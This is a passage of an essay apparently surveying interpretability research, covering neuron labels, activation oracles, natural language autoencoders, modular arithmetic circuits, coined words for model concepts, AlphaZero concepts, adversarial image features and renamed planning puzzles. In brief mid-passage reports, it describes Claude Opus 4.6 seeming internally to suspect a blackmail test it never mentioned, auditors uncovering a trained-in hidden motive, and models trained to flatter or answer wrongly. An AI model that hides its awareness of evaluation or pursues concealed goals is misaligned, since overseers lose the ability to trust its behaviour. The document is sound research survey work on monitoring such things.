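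An auditor must choose whether to count "diy" and "do it yourself" as one thing or two, much as Nirenburg and Raskin had to choose whether an opening and the thing that fills it should share the concept WINDOW. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. The 90% figure therefore depends on both the network and how broad a label the auditor will accept.

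In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron contributes. When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the vector that the transformer keeps for the current word. They interpreted these fixed vectors with a method called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

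One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on texts about the Gospel of John. The two topics have little in common except the name, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". The automatic label described only the inputs and didn't include the name. The correct description is that the neuron helps the model produce the name "John", whether it belongs to a person or a thing.

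The J-lens can show only so much here, because it was designed to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, think these representations sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The J-lens will naturally find content that can be described in a few words, and it may be a poor guide to the rest.

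Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, put labels through harder tests than the 2023 score. They worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. Then they tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model had to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
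- They switched the neuron off, which damaged the network's predictions, then put in activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitute could repair.
- A model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative, because a label passes only if it predicts activations that the rest of the network can use. The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a neuron fires on all kinds of pets, the label "dogs" will still separate its firings from random text well, because random text seldom mentions other pets. Texts about cats and wolves would be a stricter comparison.

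These results also apply mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this by showing that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the network's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. This supports the counting method in the last row of the table about dogs, although a small average rise could hide a large one on a few unusual texts.

Their measurement covered one model and left out a component of it that is always active. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated it on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if every label were correct,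 a person would have to read about 286,000 of them for a single token in that model. The same group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure but has not yet published a result.

Other researchers are unconvinced for different reasons. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts, one of Huang's co-authors, considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Evidence from AlexNet, another early image network, also points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet's single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations of its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. However, AlexNet is an old design, and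 Cammarata argues that old designs were the problem.

Part of the disagreement may come from looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where each vector has to hold a lot of information, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. If so, individual neurons could have good labels, but people would still need something like a sparse autoencoder to read the residual stream.

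Directions in the stream can also be hard to describe in words. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it to the activations. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task on their own, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. In the two-unit example, doubling A gave more of A, and adding B left the reading for A unchanged. Hewitt's vectors don't behave like that, so a description of one would have to mention its strength and what else is present. He trained the vectors to do this, so his results show that it can happen, but not how often it happens in normal use.

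### Whole sentences instead of labels

A label describes one unit or direction, but a network has many active at once. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe a whole activation vector in sentences. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a model takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. To train the answering model, they needed activations with known contents, so they gave the model being studied an instruction, such as to bring quantum mechanics into the conversation. They then knew the correct answer to a question about what that model would do.

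In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. They found that the models also worked in settings very different from their training. In one test, a model played the word game Taboo, where it had to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. Given the model's activations, the oracle named both the goal and the secret word.

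An oracle can also answer correctly by guessing from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle might use an activation to work out what the surrounding text says, and then answer from that. For example, if the activations come from a conversation full of hints about leaves and bark, the oracle could recover the hints and guess "tree". Its answer would not show whether the first model had represented the word. One way to check is to give the same conversation to two models, only one of which has learned the secret word. If the oracle names "tree" for both, it is guessing from the text.

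The question put to an oracle may also hint at an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. When the researchers asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle confidently made up a reason involving memorable brand names.

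### What a rebuilt activation can show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic prefer a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and describes it in a few short passages. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone. The verbalizer receives more reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

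The score compares the reconstruction's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation, so guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. For three Claude models, the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This is a much stricter test than asking people whether a description seems to fit, because a vague description fits thousands of activations and wouldn't help the reconstructor get close to a particular one. Anything the reconstructor recovers beyond the average must have come through the text.

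The remaining 20% to 40% of the variation may still be possible to put into words, because each description has fewer than 500 tokens and scores were still rising slowly as training continued.

However, a perfect score on this test doesn't show that the descriptions are true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cat" for activations about dogs and "dog" for activations about cats, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. Every description would be false, but the score would still be perfect. The score can't rule out this swap, just as the axioms couldn't rule out the swapped interpretation of the knowledge base about Fido and Felix. The verbalizer could even use a meaningless symbol such as "G0034", as long as the reconstructor had learned which activations it stood for.

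Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the reconstruction score does not require a description to be readable, or even to relate to the activation's content. They therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, then use a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to that style. In some early runs without this first stage, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the scores kept improving.

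To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the researchers changed them and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made little difference. If the code had depended on exact wording or order, these changes would have made the reconstruction much worse. But they probably would not have exposed a code that consistently swapped "dog" and "cat", because the French translation would preserve the swap by using *chien* for "dog" and *chat* for "cat".

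Comparing descriptions of a network's internal representations with the original text gives mixed results. The descriptions usually get the general subject right but get many details wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. In another, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned.

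Such errors can be useful to the reconstructor. It can infer from the name of a Korean chronicle that the subject is Korean history, so a plausible false claim can raise the score nearly as much as a true one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, and removing a relevant false claim did more harm than removing an irrelevant one. The pattern was too noisy for checking individual claims. They found it more reliable to look for claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

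None of this applies directly to the claims people most want to check, which are about the model rather than the text. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, it never said it suspected a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". There is no text to compare this with. Anthropic reports similar descriptions on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell, or at least didn't rise, when researchers rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests.

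Šekrst and Geld reply that these comparisons show only that some state of the model differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could be a belief that this is a test, or it could just track artificial prompts or the typical format of a benchmark, and the results would be the same. They argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They seem right to question the word "belief", but a state that reliably tracks artificial prompts is worth knowing about even if calling it "suspicion" overstates what it is.

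Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. After Claude read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then ended its next line with "mouse" or a word that went with the new rhyme, such as "house". If the description were a private code, editing its English would not have had such a predictable effect.

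In a second experiment, the model was asked for an odd number and given a hint that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because adding the word "mouse" might just make a model say "mouse", whereas "penalty" is not a number. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may be responding as it would to a new instruction in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the state is a belief about rewards.

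There is also evidence that the descriptions contain more than a retelling of the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could work out a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of a student writing in English. The model received either the text or descriptions of activations from several points in it, and did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. So the activations held information about the writers that the model did not report when asked about the text itself, and the verbalizer had put some of it into words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found, using word analogies, that parts of a description correspond systematically to parts of an activation, which would be surprising if the descriptions were arbitrary codes.

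The descriptions have also led people to facts they could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the one word in the question, "vodka", that might have suggested it. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. In a more demanding test, automated auditors had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic, the auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

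### Labels as hypotheses

A label is a hypothesis about what a feature will fire on and, if it is any good, about what will happen when somebody changes the feature. Researchers can revise it. Suppose they read the 200 texts that weren't about dogs and find that 170 of them are about cats, hamsters and other pets. The collection contains 300 texts about these other pets. With the label "pets", 260 of the 290 firings are correct, or 90% instead of 31%. But the feature now fires on a smaller share of the texts its label covers, 260 of 400, or 65%. "Pets, especially dogs" is probably better than either label, though Huang and colleagues find that kind of label hard to test.

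A feature label such as "deception" is more likely to mislead people than one such as "dogs". The label may be based on twenty passages from crime fiction and spy stories, and people who later see the feature fire while a model is answering a customer may conclude that the model is lying. McDermott warned about the same mistake when he objected to a loop named UNDERSTAND, though in this case a language model chose the name. Demand for such labels is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and now works more on monitoring them for misbehaviour that the models don't put into words.

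McDermott's test works here too. If the researchers call the feature 34,817, they can ask whether their record of what it fires on and what changes when they alter it would persuade anyone that the model is lying. The record would not be persuasive if it contained only the passages that suggested the label. It would be more persuasive if the feature fired when the model gave a false answer despite demonstrably having the correct information, but not when the model truthfully summarised a spy novel or made an honest mistake. It would be better still if suppressing the feature made the model give the true answer, and suppressing other features of similar strength did not.

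Labels that pass such tests are already useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their labels and partly by what the neurons add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as specially trained vectors did. This is a considerable improvement on 2023, when neurons chosen by their labels mostly had no more effect than neurons chosen at random.

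## Concepts that no existing word expresses

When a label fails its tests, as "days of the week" did for a neuron that ignored Thursday, the labelling model may simply have chosen badly. It is also possible that no good label exists. Whether that would threaten the expressibility claim depends on what is missing, and four situations are worth keeping apart:

- No single word fits, but a short phrase does, such as "a disc that belongs to the player about to move" in Othello-GPT.
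- Only a long description fits, perhaps a page of text or some mathematics.
- Nobody has written a description that fits, but people can pick up the concept from examples, and could then give it a name.
- People can neither use a description nor learn from examples.

Short phrases are no threat to the expressibility claim, but the other situations need a closer look.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers return to zero on reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Their limit was 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number was an arbitrary token, with no sign that 20 comes after 19. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right.

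By working through its weights, they found that the network turns each number into an angle. On a twelve-hour clock an hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The network computes the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
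```

For 9 and 5 this gives:

```
cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866
```

Those are the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is indeed five hours after nine. To pick an answer, the network gives every candidate a score. If z is the candidate's angle, the score is:

```
cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z
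```

Candidate 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, the highest possible value. Candidate 3 scores 0.866, and candidate 8, opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answers would score about 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network widens the gap by using five circles. Adding one to a number moves its point by 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and an answer that is one too high gets about −2.

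This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error, already tiny, fell to about a fifth of its original value. When they removed the five circles from the network, it did no better than chance.

The algorithm can be described fairly well in English. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as "representing numbers as rotations and composing these rotations together". But a short description can fit more than one algorithm. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), later work found that transformers arrange the numbers in circles and then apply one of two algorithms, "Clock" or the less familiar "Pizza". "It treats numbers as points on a circle" is true of both. The formulas distinguish them, and a longer description would too.

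### Whether mathematics counts as natural language

Wilks would not accept the exact statement of the algorithm as a counterexample to the expressibility claim, even though trigonometry is not a natural language, because he considers mathematics and other formalisms parasitic on natural language. The philosopher Colin McGinn goes further in *Formal Languages and Natural Languages*, arguing that formal languages are part of natural language because people can read every formula aloud as an English sentence, if a stilted one.

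In an article quoted in *The New Language of Mathematics*, Daniel Silver sets out the opposite idea, that if mathematics is a language, it should be independent of ordinary languages, just as nobody needs French to understand Russian. The history of mathematical notation partly supports both views. According to Wolfram Science, most of the basic notation of algebra and calculus came from shortened and idealised ordinary language, but an important early motive was to avoid depending on any particular language.

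The expressibility claim doesn't depend on who is right. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi wrote an algebra textbook entirely in words. The identity for cosines can also be stated in words: the cosine of the sum of two angles is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines. Anyone who objects to "cosine" can replace it with a sentence about points on a circle. So the network's algorithm can be expressed in English, though somewhat tediously.

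The claim about understanding is less plausible. Hardly anyone could follow the calculation from spoken sentences alone, and Nanda and colleagues used formulas and measurements to work out what the network was doing. Even if they first learned it through English, the notation let them discover things they would not have found by talking.

### Teaching a model a new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. They want people to coin new words, or neologisms, for the machine's concepts. A good neologism would be precise enough to be informative and general enough to be worth reusing, like "doomscroll". It would also discourage people from assuming they already know what it means. If a neuron seems to track sentiment, for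 example, they would add a small M, for "machine", to the word "sentiment". McDermott gave similar advice, but suggested a meaningless label, G0034.

Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding. The rest of the model is unchanged, so it behaves as before on prompts without the word. In one experiment, the new word stood for variety, and a Gemma model (one of Google's smaller, open models) had to guess a number from 1 to 9 repeatedly. Without the word, it strongly favoured 5 and 7, so its chance of having found the right number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, compared with 69% after ten random guesses. With the word in the prompt, its guesses became far more varied.

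Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to teach people one of a model's concepts. They had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best and worst. The word means roughly "good, by Gemma's scoring". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word had a modest effect. People did learn from it that Gemma gives refusals low scores, but that is easy to say in ordinary English.

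A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), examined whether a model can explain a word it has learned only from examples. The researchers trained a Gemma model on words for seven concepts, with 2,100 examples each, then asked it for synonyms. They also asked it twelve open-ended questions, and a second model condensed its answers into one long description.

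They did not take these explanations on trust. They put the synonym or the description into the prompt where the new word had been, and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour (0%) towards the training examples (100%):

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
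| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a long description did nearly as well as the new word, while a single existing word did much worse. A reasonable defender of the expressibility claim would predict this result. But it is a weak test of the claim, because all seven concepts began as English instructions that the researchers gave to the model that wrote the training examples, such as an instruction to flatter the user.

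The individual scores can also mislead. English can state the last concept completely ("use the word 'like' a lot"), so the 32% reflects a poor description rather than a limit of English. The description for wrong answers called for things like random strings of characters and produced worse answers than the training examples did, which suggests that it describes a different concept.

One of the synonyms Gemma generated for the word for single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same phrase, the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Few English speakers would guess that "a lack answer" means a short one, so Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

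This case is awkward for Wilks, who argued that a person who reads a symbol as a word brings in that word's senses, because here the symbol is an English word and its senses mislead the reader. It is less clear that the models share a hidden vocabulary. Both come from Google, so they may have picked up the same quirk in training, and "lack" is fairly close to "less". Other synonyms from Gemma may reflect where the embedding started as much as what it had learned. The researchers started each new embedding from that of an existing word, either "accurate" or "single". The synonyms for short answers included "exact" and "precise", and those for frequent use of "like" included "solitary" and "lone".

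A further experiment used the concept of an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. Nobody would have learned this concept from ordinary English. The model produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a trained word. The concept can be defined exactly in one sentence, but a person couldn't work out from that definition how to write such an answer, or how to recognise one without running Gemini.

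### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

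AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and rated lower. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high as the others at every step. They also penalized the size of the direction's components, which kept most of them at zero. Each direction was a candidate concept, and positions that met the same conditions served as examples of it.

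The next stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished version's move in the concept's positions, and trained it on some of those positions. They dropped the concept if the earlier version didn't improve on the rest. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because games between human grandmasters accounted for them at least as well as AlphaZero's games did.

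The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new ones. The researchers never gave the players a name or definition for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Rise in percentage points |
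|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last rise as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 of 16.) Overall, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

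The best players in the world learned something from very few examples, which is remarkable, but it is less certain what they learned. As a comparison, the earlier versions of AlphaZero also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less. There was no such comparison for the grandmasters, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may partly have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general.

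Two puzzles for the same concept show how hard it is to put that concept into words. In the first, the grandmaster moved White's bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats to that square. The pawn move exposes Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

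Anyone who plays chess can follow these explanations, but it is hard to say what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and they admit that it may not capture the concept. They also think that a truly new concept may need a new term. The grandmaster who studied this one solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so perhaps the grandmaster learned something that chess has no word for. Or perhaps AlphaZero groups these positions for reasons that don't form a single idea for a person.

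*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in another chess network. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The paper calls the deeper representations alien. That description may be premature, since linear probes also seemed unable to read the board in Othello-GPT until researchers found the right labels.

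### Patterns that people cannot see

Chess concepts can at least be taught with examples, but some of the features that image networks use can't. Somebody can change a picture of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network now classifies it as a cat. Many researchers had treated this well-known weakness as a malfunction, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the change adds a pattern that tends to appear in real photographs of cats but that people can't see.

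"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and as robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Suppose a feature reads 0.2 on pictures of dogs and −0.2 on pictures of cats, and an invisible change can shift the reading by 0.5. The feature perfectly separates unaltered pictures of dogs from those of cats. But an adversary can push a dog's reading down to −0.3, so the feature is useful but not robust.

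To test the idea, they altered every training picture until a standard network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection consisted of mislabelled photographs. They trained fresh networks on it and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels:

| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
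| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. In the last row, a network that learned from visible shapes should do worse than guessing, because if every dog is labelled "cat" in training, it should call ordinary dogs cats. These networks did far better, so they must have learned from the invisible changes.

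Later work has narrowed the conclusion but hasn't overturned the experiment. Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information leaks into the random version, though leakage can hardly explain the fixed version, where visible information points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial pictures from which a new network can't learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. If so, they contain no concept that a word could express. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the remaining features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

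Some of these features still predict the right class in pictures the network has never processed, which makes them the hardest case for the expressibility claim. Anyone with the network's weights can describe such a feature by writing down the formula that computes it. The formula identifies the feature, as three numbers identify a shade of red, but people can also look at the shade. Nobody can see which of two pictures contains the feature, so examples don't help either. If a statement has to convey what a feature is and not just identify it, these features are counterexamples to the claim for now.

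People may eventually be able to describe some features they can't see. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees see and people don't, and botanists can describe them because cameras turn them into visible patterns. A similar method might work for an image feature that is a faint texture, but it seems less promising for one that is an intricate function of thousands of pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues favour changing the networks instead. They built a training set that mostly lacked the invisible features, and networks trained on it were much harder to fool. They argue that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

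### Whether a name is enough

There is a quick argument that natural language can express any learnable concept. Anyone who can learn a concept can name it, and the name can become an English word, since English gains new words all the time. If grandmasters called AlphaZero's concept "tarrow", they could discuss whether tarrow suits a position, and English would then express the concept.

Naming a concept doesn't by itself explain it. Labeling a list of 16,384 numbers "tarrow" explains the numbers no better than labeling it G0034, an arbitrary symbol. Hewitt and colleagues, who call for new words, accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. They also grant that any concept may have a description in existing words, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. These concessions leave them with a weaker claim than their paper's title suggests, and their remaining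 case against the existing vocabulary is mostly practical. People could get by without the word "house", but they would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could never form "houseboat".

Both the argument and the reply go too far. If a bare name were enough, the expressibility claim could never fail for anything a person can point to, and it would be empty as a claim about English. But people learn "red" from examples too, and nobody concludes that English can't express red. A fairer test is whether people who have learned the word can apply it to new cases. The grandmasters' results on new puzzles suggest that "tarrow" could pass, at least for some concepts and some players. A name for one of the invisible image features would fail, because people would have to run the network every time to know whether it applied.

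A word can be meaningful even if people need an instrument to detect what it describes. People can't sense radioactivity, but "radioactive" is meaningful because physicists know what causes radioactivity, what it does to a body and how to block it. For most of the invisible features, people so far know only which network computes them and which class they favour.

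## Language models given arbitrary tokens, or vectors, in place of words

Language models write readable text, which ought to make them easier to understand than a chess program or an image network, provided they rely on what their words mean. A program that compares symbols gives the same answers when arbitrary symbols (gensyms) replace its English names. A model trained on English text might give different answers, and researchers have tested this by renaming things in puzzles.

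### The same puzzle under other names

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a hand rearranges blocks into stacks. The hand moves one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack one from another.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, gave language models the ordinary puzzle and a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The rules are identical, but unrelated words replace the names of the actions and predicates. This is the action of picking up a block in both versions, in a shortened notation:

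```
PICK-UP(x)                          ATTACK(x)
  needs:        CLEAR(x)              needs:        PROVINCE(x)
                ON-TABLE(x)                         PLANET(x)
                HAND-EMPTY                          HARMONY
  makes true:   HOLDING(x)            makes true:   PAIN(x)
  makes false:  CLEAR(x)              makes false:  PROVINCE(x)
                ON-TABLE(x)                         PLANET(x)
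                HAND-EMPTY                          HARMONY
```

Suppose block b is on block c, and the goal is to have c on b. The ordinary solution is to unstack b from c, put down b, pick up c and stack c on b. In the disguised version, the same steps are to "feast" b from c, "succumb" b, "attack" c and "overcome" c from b. Anyone who follows the rules carefully can find this plan without realizing that the puzzle is about blocks.

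The idea of a disguised planning puzzle comes from McDermott, who created an earlier one called Mystery, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). McDermott's renaming test was about whether people would still be impressed by a program without its English names, while Mystery Blocksworld tests whether the program still works without them.

Early language models mostly failed at disguised planning problems. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary problems, but only 4.3% when misleading words replaced the usual ones and 2% when random strings did. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that it had probably been matching patterns. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model trained on planning problems solved none of the disguised ones. Even when the researchers supplied the first step, it tended to answer with ordinary Blocksworld actions, which weren't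 available in the disguised puzzle.

Later models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks covering eight kinds of puzzle. The tasks are far harder than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models attempted every task both with its normal names and with all the names replaced by random strings, and a program checked their plans.

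| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program, so names make no difference to it. Every language model that solved any tasks solved fewer without the normal names. The drop ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4.1, which solved none of the renamed tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed tasks.

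In that reasoning, Gemini often identified the puzzle. For instance, it recognised Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the pattern of the rules alone. It consistently recognised four of the eight puzzles and never recognised the other four, so its training may have helped with some of them. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, so recognising a puzzle doesn't seem to explain how well it coped.

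Like the matching of embeddings, this weakens Wilks's premise that nobody can tell from a gensym what it represents. When a complete set of rules is written in random strings, a reader who knows the same rules under other names can sometimes work out what the strings represent.

Success with strange names still varies a lot between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of its Mystery Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 only 33%. The names can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5.4's low score, because it also solved only 49% of the problems in a logistics puzzle with ordinary names. When GPT-5.4 helped translate the disguised problems into a formal planning language and a conventional planner did the search, the success rate rose to 100%. Another language model graded all these answers,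 which is less reliable than running the plans.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated the effect of names by replacing them in stages with meaningless tokens in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 problems with the normal names, 19 with half of them replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length, so the problems themselves had not become harder, though the sample is small.

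### Relations without labels

Knowledge bases raise the same question, since many large ontologies identify their concepts by codes. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing logical reasoning in language models, requires a sound reasoner to reach the same conclusions when the predicates are consistently renamed.

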